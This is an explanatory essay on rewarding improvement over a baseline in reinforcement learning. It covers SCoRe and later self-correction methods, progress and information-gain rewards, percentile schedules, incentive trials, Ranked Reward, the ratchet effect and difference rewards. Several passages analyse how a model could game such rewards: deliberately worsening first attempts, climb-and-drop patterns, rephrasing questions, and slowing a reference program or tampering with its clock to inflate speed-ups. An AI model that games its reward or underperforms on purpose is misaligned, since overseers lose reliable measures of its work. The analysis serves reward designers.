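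On average, then, SCoRe's bonus should act like an ordinary reward for the second answer multiplied by 11. That makes the second attempt count for more than both the first attempt and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Subtracting r₁ may still reduce noise. Training a model with 11r₂ in place of the bonus would test whether the comparison itself helps. The experiment without the bonus removed both the comparison and the extra weight, so it could not separate their effects.

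Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α = 1, and the model again learned not to correct itself. That run did not test for deliberate mistakes, because the weight on the first attempt was still positive (1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2). At that discount factor, the weight becomes negative when α exceeds 1.25, and with α = 10 it would be −7.

Two other safeguards protect the first attempt: its own reward in the second stage and the penalty for drifting. The results show no clear sign that the model spoiled its first attempts. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, a drop of two problems out of 164.

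A designer who wants to add up the rewards could remove the incentive by measuring improvement from a blank page, as with the essay drafts. The first attempt would then earn a bonus of αr₁, and the total would be r₁ + (1 + α)r₂. SCoRe applies the same weights to the two attempts in practice, but under the summed reward the first attempt would also get credit for helping the second. SCoRe doesn't give this credit, so a model has no incentive to try a risky method first just because its failure would be informative.

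### Self-correction since SCoRe

Later methods also keep the first answer out of the bonus. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) has a model write a short reflection on a failed attempt and then try again. Only the reflection earns a reward, so neither answer is rewarded directly. First attempts still improved, and on a test of function calls, almost all the trained models did better with one attempt than their untrained versions did with two. A second attempt after reflection added another 4.7% on average. A trained 7-billion-parameter model beat an untrained one ten times its size when both had two attempts. Since the same network writes both the reflections and the answers, learning to describe mistakes may also have taught it to avoid them.

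*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to revise the code. An optional fixed bonus is added when the second version scores higher than the first. A rise from 10 to 11 earns the same bonus as a rise from 10 to 80, and a drop brings no penalty beyond the lower score itself. If the bonus also counted toward the first version's reward, the model could earn it by leaving out a minor detail at first and restoring it in the revision.

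The first stage of *MM-ReCoder* gives the model no incentive to write a worse first version, because it compares several revisions of the same first version. A worse first version would make the bonus easier to earn for all of them, so none would gain an advantage. In the second stage, the first versions also vary, and the incentive could return, depending on how credit is shared. First versions improved during training, so the model does not seem to have learned to make them worse on purpose.

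*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that a bonus was not enough. Training a model to answer and to correct itself at the same time limited how well it learned to correct. Changing only the reward led to reward hacking and mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. The remedy was to train self-correction by itself first. This fits the SCoRe results, where removing the separate first stage did slightly more harm than removing the bonus.

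### Progress within a solution

A model doesn't have to finish an answer before it can earn a reward for improvement. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

To estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from any point in a solution, a program has a model finish the solution from there many times and counts the right answers. If 5 of 20 completions are right, the chance is about 0.25. Doing this throughout training would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues train a second model, a process advantage verifier, to predict the result of this sampling.

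Suppose a solution has three steps, and the chance of success goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.4, and finally to 1 when the answer turns out to be right. The steps earn +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. These add up to 0.8, the final score of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.2.

A progress reward can add nothing to a reward for the final answer, depending on how the algorithm assigns credit. If each step gets credit for its own progress and all later progress, the step's total credit is the final score minus the chance of success just before the step. That chance is a baseline the step cannot affect, so the average update is the same as if the model had been rewarded for the final answer alone. This is true whichever model finishes the solutions used to estimate the chance of success.

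Crediting each step with only its own progress makes no difference either, if the model in training generates the completions. A step's progress is then its advantage, which the policy gradient already uses. Adding α times the advantage multiplies the average update by 1 + α without changing its direction.

### Whose chance of success?

To get new information, Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress only and have a different policy, called the prover, finish the solutions. The total credit for a step is

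the model's own chance of success after the step + α × (progress measured with the prover)

One simple prover is the same model given four tries, which succeeds if any of them is right. If the model's chance of success in one try after a step is p, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. A step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's chance from 0.19 to 0.34, so the reward is about three times the model's own progress. But raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the prover's chance only from 0.974 to 0.992. Any two next steps rank in the same order by the prover's chance as by the model's, but using the prover's chance gives more weight to small gains on hard problems.

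A step that helps a separate prover model may not help the model in training. Suppose the prover starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem. An elegant step raises this to 90%, but the model in training can finish from there only 5% of the time. A plodding step raises the prover's chance to 60% and leaves the model with a 40% chance. If the prover's improvement is weighted by α = 3, the elegant step gets 0.05 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.25 and the plodding one gets 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the step from which the model is more likely to fail earns the higher reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can change which behaviour scores best. Setlur and colleagues' theory therefore requires a prover that distinguishes clearly between the model's steps but doesn't rank them too differently from the model's own chances of success.

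The prover does not need to be stronger than the model. Hardly any progress can be measured with a very weak prover, which fails from almost any step, or with a very strong one, which succeeds from almost any step. When a 27-billion-parameter model searched for solutions, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the larger model as its own prover.

The difference between absolute and improvement rewards becomes important when the prover is strong. Suppose the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, and the model's next step only restates the question. The prover's chance of success is still 95%, so an absolute reward gives 0.95 for this step and for every further restatement, while an improvement reward gives zero. When Setlur and colleagues trained models with the absolute scores of strong provers, the models learned to rephrase the question instead of solving it.

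The absolute score is still useful for deciding which partial solutions to continue. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step has the higher absolute score, but only the second makes progress. Setlur and colleagues combine the two measures because a search that always keeps the highest absolute scores may abandon promising approaches too early. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the combination was about eight times as compute-efficient as the absolute score alone.

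They then used reinforcement learning to train models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both became more than 7% more accurate with the progress reward than with a reward for only the final answer, and they needed about a sixth as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both was a 2-billion-parameter model, even though both models soon outperformed it during training.

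The saving in training steps does not include the computation needed to build the verifier. For each starting model, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 partial solutions and estimated each one's chance of success from 20 completions, for a total of more than 6 million completions per model. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used only 320,000 answers, in 10,000 batches of 32. The method may still be worthwhile for its accuracy, but it does not obviously save computation overall.

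### Progress in long reasoning

Reasoning models often try several approaches before they answer. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide this reasoning into episodes, which end where the model changes direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". To measure progress, they interrupt the model after an episode, tell it that time is up, and check how often its best guess is right. An episode receives a bonus reward if it makes the guess more accurate.

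Unlike SCoRe, this does not require each attempt to be better than the one before. A failed approach can earn a bonus if it rules something out and so improves the next guess.

Qu and colleagues first examined an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its guesses improved steadily when it used 6 to 10 episodes, but when it used more than 40, they did not improve with each episode and sometimes became worse. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote among several guesses often did better. A reward for the final answer does not discourage episodes that fail to improve the guess, because every episode in a successful answer gets the same credit.

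If the bonuses for a whole answer were added together, the intermediate accuracies would cancel, leaving the final accuracy minus that of the initial guess. The training method instead cuts the reasoning off at a random point and generates some continuations in which the model answers immediately and others in which it reasons further. Suppose one of four immediate answers is right, while three of four are right after further reasoning. The average score is 0.5, so reasoning further scores 0.25 above average and answering immediately scores 0.25 below. If further reasoning made no difference to accuracy, neither option would have an advantage.

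Qu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics tests. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with GRPO and to 47.1% with the progress bonus. Another model's average rose from 54.5% to 55.0% with GRPO and to 55.9% with the bonus. The paper correctly describes the gains with the bonus as two to three times those with GRPO, but the two methods' scores differ by only about 1 percentage point.

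The gain in efficiency at the time of use was clearer. Models trained for progress needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than models trained with GRPO to reach the same accuracy. Penalising long answers worked much worse, reducing the second model's average from 54.5% to 50.8%. However, training for progress takes more computation, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods using the same total amount.

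### Information gain for search agents

An agent that answers questions by searching may take many turns before it produces an answer that can be scored. IGPO, a 2025 method, rewards each turn. As *A²TGPO* (2026) explains, the training program knows the true answer, so it can calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer after every turn. The reward for a turn is the change in this probability, called its information gain. The last turn instead earns a reward for the final answer.

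Suppose the model's probability for the true answer starts at 0.05 and moves to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.70 after three searches. The searches earn +0.25, −0.05 and +0.45, a total of 0.65. The sum stops before the answer turn, so it depends on the model's probability just before it answers rather than on the final outcome. An agent that gathers the right evidence and then answers wrongly keeps its 0.65.

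*CIGPO* (2026) measures the probability with a frozen copy of a model, so the standard does not shift during training. If the model being trained were used instead, it might learn some answers well enough not to need the search, and the same search would then earn less reward. *CIGPO* also credits each turn only with its own gain. Setlur and colleagues' reward likewise combined separate credit with a different model for measuring progress, which kept the reward from cancelling.

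It also uses the logarithm of the probability. In the example, the three searches would then earn +1.79, −0.18 and +1.03. The first search now earns the most because it made the true answer six times as probable, while the third made it 2.8 times as probable.

Developers can use measurements of improvement without adding them to the reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which lines of search to explore further during training, but rewards only a correct final answer. An error in measuring the gain might waste some searches, but it would not increase the agent's reward.

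### With guidance and without

A model's performance without help can also serve as the baseline. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied whether models can use good instructions and ignore bad ones. They trained two models with only plausible but misleading workflows, which are lists of steps to follow. One model solved mathematics problems, and the other bought products on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

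Their main reward was absolute and depended only on the result. As an alternative, they tried an improvement reward:

score with the workflow − average score without it

For each task, the model made eight runs guided by the workflow and eight without it. If it succeeded in six of the eight unguided runs, the baseline was 0.75, so a guided success earned 0.25 and a guided failure −0.75. The model was trained only on the guided runs, so it had no direct incentive to do badly without guidance.

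The table gives success rates in per cent on 500 WebShop tasks and on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The last two rows average three versions in which the useful steps ended at different points.

| Workflow in the test | WebShop, absolute | WebShop, improvement | AIME, absolute | AIME, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 29.6 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Good | 34.8 | 34.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
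| Misleading | 30.8 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Good, then none | 33.7 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| Good, then misleading | 33.1 | 32.9 | 74.4 | 70.0 |

Neither reward consistently won. The differences are also small, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

The baseline proof implies roughly this result, because the average of the unguided runs does not depend on what the model does in a guided run. But only the absolute version went through ordinary GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

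Wang and colleagues note that workflows helped slightly more on WebShop after training with the improvement reward. A good workflow raised success by 4.4 points, compared with 2.8 after training with the absolute reward. But the model trained with the improvement reward did worse both with the good workflow and without any, and it gained more because it started lower, like Writer A.

### Speed-up over reference code

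When a model writes or optimises software, a natural reward is how much faster its program runs than a reference program for the same task:

speed-up = reference time / new time

If the reference program takes 12 seconds and the new one takes 3, the speed-up is 4. The speed-up is a ratio, but its logarithm is a difference, log(reference time) − log(new time), so the logarithm is an improvement reward in the usual sense. For a single task with a fixed reference, programs rank in the same order whether they are compared by speed-up, its logarithm or running time.

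Relative and absolute rewards can disagree when a model has to do well on several tasks. Suppose two reference programs take 10 seconds each. Model A speeds up the first program ninefold and leaves the second unchanged, while model B speeds up both fourfold. Model A has the higher average speed-up, 5 compared with 4, but its programs take 11.1 seconds in total and model B's take 5. Averaging the logarithms of the speed-ups would favour model B, because it gives less weight to a single very large speed-up.

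A weak reference inflates the reward. If the 12-second program has an obvious inefficiency and any competent programmer would have written a 4-second one, a model can be rewarded for a threefold speed-up that took only routine work. Across many tasks, it may learn to fix careless code instead of finding better methods. Comparing against the best known program avoids this, but early in training the model may rarely beat that program, so it would learn little from a reward given only for beating it.

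The problem is worse if the model can alter the reference. Code that changes a shared file or occupies the processor while the reference is running could raise the reference time from 12 seconds to 60, and a 3-second program would then appear 20 times as fast. This is like spoiling the first attempt, except that the model slows down someone else's program. A program can also look fast by skipping part of the work or interfering with the clock, which would defeat an absolute reward for running time as well. Designers can time the reference beforehand on a separate machine and store the result, then check the new program's output and measure its running time from outside the program.

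## Standards that rise with the learner's own record

A reference time that designers measure and store beforehand never changes, so once a learner beats it easily, further wins are no longer evidence of progress. A baseline set by the learner's own record rises as the learner improves. Animal trainers used this method long before machine learning researchers did.

### Successive approximation

An untrained rat may not press a lever for a long time, so a trainer who wants it to do so first rewards it for turning towards the lever, later only for going up to it, and finally only for pressing it. Psychologists call this shaping, which Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, define as reinforcing successive approximations to the target. In this kind of shaping the trainer keeps changing what counts as good enough, whereas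 potential-based shaping adds a hint to the task's reward.

If the standard rises too slowly, the trainer keeps rewarding the wrong behaviour, and if it rises too fast, the learner stops earning rewards. Berardi and colleagues asked 54 students to click on a blank screen to find a hidden circle with a radius of 100 pixels. At first a pleasant tone followed any click within 400 pixels of the centre, and this limit shrank to 100 over the first ten rewards. Tightening the limit quickly at first and slowly later worked best, and tightening it in even steps came second. Each search lasted at most 50 clicks, so the result may not apply to habits that take months to change.

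### The percentile schedule

A percentile schedule takes the standard from the learner's own recent behaviour. Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century*, recommends it as a way to make training consistent between trainers while still adapting to each learner. The trainer chooses the share w of responses to reward and the number m of recent responses to remember. Each new response must beat the k-th lowest of the last m, where

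k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

The formula assumes that behaviour has no trend. A new response is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places when ranked with the last m responses. It beats the k-th lowest of those m responses in m + 1 − k of the places, so its chance of a reward is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which equals w.

With m = 9 and w = 0.5, k is (9 + 1) × 0.5 = 5. *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of nine daily step counts, ranked from lowest to highest: 1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, 5,890, 6,402, 7,301 and 10,103. The fifth lowest is 5,552, so the walker has to beat that the next day. Someone who is no more active than before will do so about half the time.

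If the walker suddenly starts taking 11,000 steps or more a day, the first five such days all earn a reward, because the fifth-lowest count in the record is still an old one. From the sixth day, the standard is one of the new counts. If the walker stays at the new level, the chance of a reward is 5/6 on the sixth day and falls daily to one half on the tenth, when all nine counts in the record are new. The extra rewards fade as the new level becomes normal, much as human trainers taper their praise. The schedule ensures that beginners get some rewards, but it also rewards people who never improve.

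Requiring a personal best is much stricter. If performance has no trend, the tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of being the best so far and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Over 100 attempts, this gives about five personal bests, and *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* warns that such rules therefore give very few rewards. The length of the record matters too. In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin used percentile schedules to keep four students working and found that the schedules worked best with a record of 20 observations.

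### Paying people to smoke less

Some clinics pay people to give up drugs or tobacco. The usual criterion is absolute, so people who never meet it earn nothing. For smokers, the test measures carbon monoxide in the breath, and a reading below 4 parts per million (ppm) means roughly a day without smoking.

Lamb, Kirby and colleagues (2004), in *Improving contingency management programs for addiction*, offered smokers who had no plans to quit up to $30 a day for five days to lower their breath carbon monoxide. Some had to get down to 4 ppm, while others only had to get below half their usual reading. More people met the easier criterion, and higher payments also helped.

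Lamb, Morral and colleagues (2004) varied the strictness of a moving standard in *Shaping smoking cessation using percentile schedules*. They paid 102 smokers for breath carbon monoxide readings at or below the 10th, 30th, 50th or 70th percentile of their own recent readings. Lower readings indicate less smoking, so the 10th percentile was the hardest standard to meet. In that group, 63% got below 4 ppm, compared with more than 90% in each of the others. A standard close to a personal best worked worse than an easier one, but the trial did not compare these moving standards with a fixed one.

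A later trial, *Shaping Smoking Cessation in Hard-to-Treat Smokers* (Lamb, Kirby and colleagues, 2010), recruited 96 people who had never been abstinent at ten baseline visits and 50 who had been at least once. Half of the treatments paid only for breath carbon monoxide readings that met a fixed criterion of 4 ppm. The others also paid for any reading below the seventh lowest of the last nine, which a smoker with unchanged habits would achieve about 70% of the time.

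Over 60 weekday visits under the fixed criterion, the hard-to-treat smokers had 42 times the other smokers' odds of ending up in one of the two unsuccessful groups, with poor or worsening results, although the confidence interval ran from 5.9 to 307. With the moving standard, the difference was not significant. That alone would be weak evidence, since a small trial can miss a real difference, but the moving standard also predicted that a smoker would improve rather than do poorly throughout (p = 0.002).

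Part of this advantage may have come from larger payments. According to *The effects of percentile versus fixed criterion schedules on smoking* (2014), people on percentile schedules typically earn more for their first abstinent reading than people with a fixed criterion. That trial paid both groups $5 for the first abstinent reading, and the payment rose by 50 cents with each further abstinent reading in a row. A third group of the trial's 93 hard-to-treat smokers received random payments. All three groups reached a first abstinent reading in similar patterns, but those with the fixed criterion were more likely to stay abstinent.

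Walking trials give the moving standard somewhat better support. Adams and colleagues gave 96 inactive adults either a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day or a goal based on the sixth lowest of their last nine daily step counts, which people should meet about 40% of the time. Over 110 days, the fixed-goal group raised its average by 2,630 steps and the adaptive group by 2,149, a difference that was not quite significant. The gains then shrank each day, by 18.3 steps with fixed goals and 7.7 with adaptive ones.

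Adams and colleagues conclude that adaptive goals did better. But if both declines were steady, the adaptive group would have caught up only around day 100 and finished about 100 steps a day ahead, so its advantage depends mainly on the trend continuing after the trial. *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions* (McEntee, Hurley and colleagues, 2023) summarises a year-long trial with 512 adults that gives more direct evidence on this. People with adaptive goals were more likely to get at least some moderate or vigorous exercise on a given day than those with a fixed goal of 30 minutes.

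### Ranked Reward

A program that learns chess by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Packing problems have no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses the agent's past scores as one. The agent tries to pack a set of items into the smallest possible box. Its absolute score is the surface area of an ideal cube that would just hold the items, divided by the surface area of the box it needs, so a perfect packing scores 1. The two-dimensional version uses perimeters instead.

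The program stores the last 250 scores and uses a chosen percentile of them, such as the 75th, as a threshold. A packing that beats the threshold earns +1, and one that falls short earns −1. Ties get +1 or −1 at random, because an agent that always earned +1 for a tie would have no incentive to improve. A perfect packing always earns +1. This is a percentile schedule with m = 250, and at the 75th percentile an agent that has stopped improving earns +1 on about a quarter of its packings.

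In training, all three thresholds led to faster learning and higher scores than the absolute reward. The table shows how the trained networks performed on test problems when they chose moves without searching ahead.

| Reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
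| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

Ranking rewards helped a great deal on three-dimensional problems but hardly at all on two-dimensional ones. The 75th-percentile threshold did best in training, but it did worse than the absolute score on the two-dimensional test problems. The 50th-percentile threshold did better than the 75th on those problems.

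Laterre and colleagues point out that in two dimensions the best score is 1 and the next best is 0.96, which a learner may find hard to tell apart. Ranking can widen that gap from 0.04 to 2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from magnifying small differences, which a fixed threshold could also do. The experiments compared ranking only with the raw score, so they cannot separate this effect from that of a rising standard.

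A threshold also leads the agent to maximise how often it beats the threshold, rather than its average score. If the threshold is 0.90, a cautious strategy that always scores 0.89 loses every game. A risky strategy that scores 0.95 half the time and 0.50 otherwise wins half its games, although its average score is only 0.725.

The record also mixes easy and hard puzzles, so an agent that handles a hard puzzle well may still score below its usual level and earn −1. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent play the same puzzle several times, but this made no difference because their puzzles were about equally hard.

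Later methods deal with varying difficulty in other ways. *Beyond Games* (2023), a survey, calls them self-competition and distinguishes them from self-play, in which the opponent's moves also change the situation the agent faces. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022) trains an agent to compress videos without exceeding a target data rate. The agent earns +1 or −1 for each episode, depending on whether it beats a moving average of its past performance.

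*Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) uses an older version of the policy's solution to the same problem as the baseline, so the baseline is lower on hard problems. The agent plans its moves against this older solution and earns a binary reward for beating it. The size of the improvement would carry more information, but late in training improvements become small and hard to estimate.

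Researchers have also used running records in language-model training. Fu and colleagues, for example, rescaled scores using a running minimum and maximum. A single record for all prompts again mixes easy prompts with hard ones. Averaging the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt avoids this, but it doesn't take the model's earlier answers into account.

### Expectations and aspirations

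People get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to ask whether such habits could help a learner. Their Q-learning agents received one of these rewards, or a weighted mixture:

- objective reward: r
- expectation reward: r − Q(s, a)
- aspiration reward: r − ρ

Here r is the task's own reward, Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and ρ is an aspiration level. Only the expectation reward takes its baseline from the agent's experience, since the designer sets the aspiration level.

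In the first tests, the agent had to find food worth 1 point in a grid of 49 squares. The researchers searched for the best settings for each reward function, then compared how much of the task's own reward the agents collected.

| Task | Objective | Expectation | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| The agent lands on a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 |
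| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

The aspiration reward performed best each time because it made the agent explore. With an aspiration of 0.9, the agent receives −0.9 for an empty square, so it soon prefers squares it has not yet visited, whose estimated values are still zero.

Dubey and colleagues report that this effect cannot be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. However, Wiewiora's argument implies that it can be when the aspiration is fixed and the task has no end. Subtracting the aspiration ρ at every step lowers all values by ρ/(1 − γ), so an agent that uses the objective reward and starts every estimate at ρ/(1 − γ) should make the same choices as the agent with the aspiration. In one of Dubey and colleagues' examples, where γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.95, the value of staying at the food settles at 100 with the objective reward and 5 with the aspiration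 reward. The difference is 0.95/0.01 = 95.

The expectation reward has a different effect. If c is its weight, the estimates stop changing when

Q(s, a) = [c·r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]/(1 + c)

Future rewards are now discounted by a factor of γ/(1 + c) per step instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this factor is 0.52, so the agent becomes short-sighted. Its estimates stay small, which helps it abandon a square quickly when the food moves. Adding the expectation reward to the aspiration reward raised the total in the last task from 2,669 to 2,846. But a short-sighted agent may pass up a large reward that is many steps away.

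A poorly chosen aspiration hurt the agent's performance. In one version of the task, set in a larger grid where food was harder to reach, the agent was returned to the start after every meal. It received a small negative reward each time it visited the start, so it came to avoid the food that sent it back there. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through raised the average total from 132 to 145.

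Dubey and colleagues also tested agents that repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain payoffs. One agent's aspiration was fixed, and another's changed on a schedule.

| Payoffs | Objective | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well spread | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Nearly equal | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Shuffled halfway through | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Constantly drifting | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

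When the options were nearly equal, comparison did not change the total reward. When payoffs drifted, an agent with a fixed aspiration did worse than one with no aspiration, and an agent with a steadily rising aspiration did best. A rising aspiration lowers the agent's estimates of the options it keeps choosing. Neglected options keep their estimates from when the aspiration was lower, so the agent goes back to try them.

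A moving standard can therefore help a simple learner explore if the designer tunes it to the environment. When the payoffs were well spread, a conventional exploration algorithm that did not change the reward did even better, with a total of 4,876.

### The ratchet effect

The agents in these simulations did not choose their own aspirations, but workers can often influence their future targets because employers base them on past output. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses how a firm must weigh the reward for good results now against tougher targets later. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) describes the classic case of Soviet planning, in which a factory that met its target got a higher one for the following years, which weakened the manager's incentive to exceed its targets.

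Suppose a worker can make 100 units a month without special effort, and that e extra units cost the worker effort worth e²/40. The firm pays 1 for each unit above the target and deducts 1 for each unit below it. The first month's target is 100. If the second month's target equals the first month's output, the total pay is

(output₁ − 100) + (output₂ − output₁) = output₂ − 100

The first month's output cancels out, so extra effort that month is wasted. The table shows the worker's best plan under this rule and two others.

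| Second month's target | Extra units, month 1 | Extra units, month 2 | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rises by half of the extra output | 10 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Equals first month's output | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Under the last rule, a worker who made 20 extra units in both months would earn 20 and put in effort worth 20, for a net gain of zero. Holding back in the first month would give the worker a net gain of 10.

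The same cancellation is useful for an essay, where only the final draft counts, but a factory sells what it makes every month, so a rule that pays only for the last month's output misses most of what the firm wants. Discounting restores a little of the incentive. If the arrangement never ends and γ is 0.9 per month, an extra unit earns the worker 1 now and loses 1 next month, which is worth 0.9 now, so the worker makes 2 extra units a month instead of 20.

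The incentive can also turn negative. If the first month's output set the target for each of the next three months, every extra unit produced in the first month would earn the worker 1 and then reduce the reward by 1 in each of the three months that followed. The worker would gain by producing less than 100. Similarly, a model may gain by deliberately doing worse on a first attempt.

People respond to this incentive. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but these almost disappeared with competition in the labour market. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that the tests in earlier research can find an effect where none exists.

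### Which learning agents could hold back

A learning agent has an incentive to lower its own standard only if its return includes rewards from after the standard changes. In Ranked Reward, each packing problem is a separate episode. A bad packing would lower the threshold for later games, but the agent's return doesn't include those games, so the agent learns only that the bad packing lost. The same is true of the video compressor, whose return also covers a single episode.

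The incentive appears when the return adds up rewards over many attempts. Suppose an agent can score anything from 1 to 10 on each attempt. It earns +1 for beating its previous score and −1 for falling below it, with ties decided at random. Scoring 10 every time earns zero on average. Climbing from 1 to 10 one point at a time, then dropping back to 1 and starting again, earns +8 every ten attempts, from nine wins and one loss.

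If the algorithm credits each attempt only with its own reward, the agent has no reason to drop back and will aim for 10. If it adds up the rewards over many attempts, the agent can learn the climb-and-drop pattern without knowing the rule for setting the standard, as long as it can tell where it is in the pattern. A language-model agent that works through a long series of tasks in one episode could learn such a pattern too if its reward for each task depended on beating its results on earlier ones.

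Even when each episode is separate, an outer search can bring the incentive back. Developers often train several versions of an agent with different settings and keep the best. If they choose the version that beats its own record most often, they will favour settings that make the agent improve slowly, because an agent that reaches its peak at once soon stops breaking records. Comparing the versions by absolute score avoids this.

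People in incentive programmes also look ahead over many goal updates. In the walking trial, where every goal moved with the participant's own record, a participant could make later goals easier by having a few lazy days. The 2010 smoking trial gave less opportunity for this, because a reading below 4 ppm always earned a payment, whatever the smoker's record. Ranked Reward likewise always rewards a perfect packing, whatever the agent's record.

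If nobody knows what a perfect score would be, a designer can use the agent's best score so far as the standard, which never falls after a bad attempt. A fixed reward for each new record would encourage the agent to beat its record by as little as possible. If the reward equals the size of the improvement, splitting one large gain into many small ones does not increase the total, because the rewards add up to the final record minus the starting one.

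## Improvement over what would have happened anyway

A learner can beat its own record because the task became easier, and a patient can recover without treatment. Suppose a patient starts with a health score of 50 and reaches 65 with treatment, but would have reached 70 without it. The score rises by 15 points but ends 5 points lower than it would have without treatment, so the treatment did harm.

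Rewarding change from the start can still lead to the right decision. If an agent only decides whether to treat this one patient, and is rewarded for the patient's change either way, it gets 20 for leaving the patient alone and 15 for treating, so it learns not to treat. But if the reward counts only the patients the agent treats, it can favor a harmful treatment. Suppose a clinic has time for one patient and can also choose a second one, who is at 50, would stay there untreated, and would reach 60 with treatment. Rewarding change from the start gives the clinic 15 for treating the first patient and 10 for treating the second, so it treats the first, who would do better untreated. Rewarding the difference from no treatment gives −5 and +10, so the clinic treats the second.

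This happens often in medicine because people tend to enter a programme when their scores are unusually bad. Those scores are partly due to chance or measurement error, so the next ones are usually better even without the programme. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake this improvement for an effect of the programme. According to *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a trial with patients who have problems in several areas of life, such improvement often left earlier studies of heavy users of care inconclusive. The trial therefore includes a control period of two to eight months before the programme begins.

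A control group doesn't help if researchers compare each group only with its own starting point. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* (Bland and Altman, 2011) shows that the risk of finding a difference where none exists can reach 50% with two groups and 75% with three. If two groups improve equally and each test has an even chance of detecting the improvement, then half the time exactly one test will detect it, and researchers may conclude that only one treatment works.

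### Paying each agent for its own contribution

A team of agents has the same problem, because a team's score can rise while one of its members does nothing useful. A difference reward pays each agent for what its presence adds:

difference reward for agent i = G(whole team) − G(team without i)

G is the team's score. In some versions the second term replaces the agent's action with a default one instead of removing the agent.

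Suppose three drones earn their team one point for each target in view. Drone A alone sees the first target, while B and C both see the second, so the team scores 2. Without A it would score 1, so A earns 1. B and C each earn 0, because without either one, the other would still see the second target. If B flies off and finds a third target, the team's score rises to 3 and B's reward rises to 1. Both rise by the same amount because B's reward is the team's score minus what the team would score without B, and B's actions don't change what is subtracted. Any action that raises B's reward therefore raises the team's score.

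Rewarding every drone with the team's score would give them the same goal, but B's reward would then also depend on everything A and C did. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested how much this noise matters. In its simulation, 168 agents each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which peaks at 2.2 with six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. There are far too many agents for all seven nights to go well, so the best plan puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

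The researchers compared three rewards. These are the group's weekly scores in a typical example after 2,000 weeks.

| Each agent's reward | Group score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| The whole group's score | 6.01 |
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |

The formula explains the ranking. An agent on the crowded night has a difference reward of almost exactly 0, and moving to a night with six visitors would earn it −0.03, so it stays. With equal shares, the same move would earn it 0.31, so agents leave the crowded night and overcrowd the others. The group's score gives agents the right incentive but a weak signal, because the choices of 167 other agents also affect it. Agents with that reward took 6,500 weeks to find the best plan, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward.

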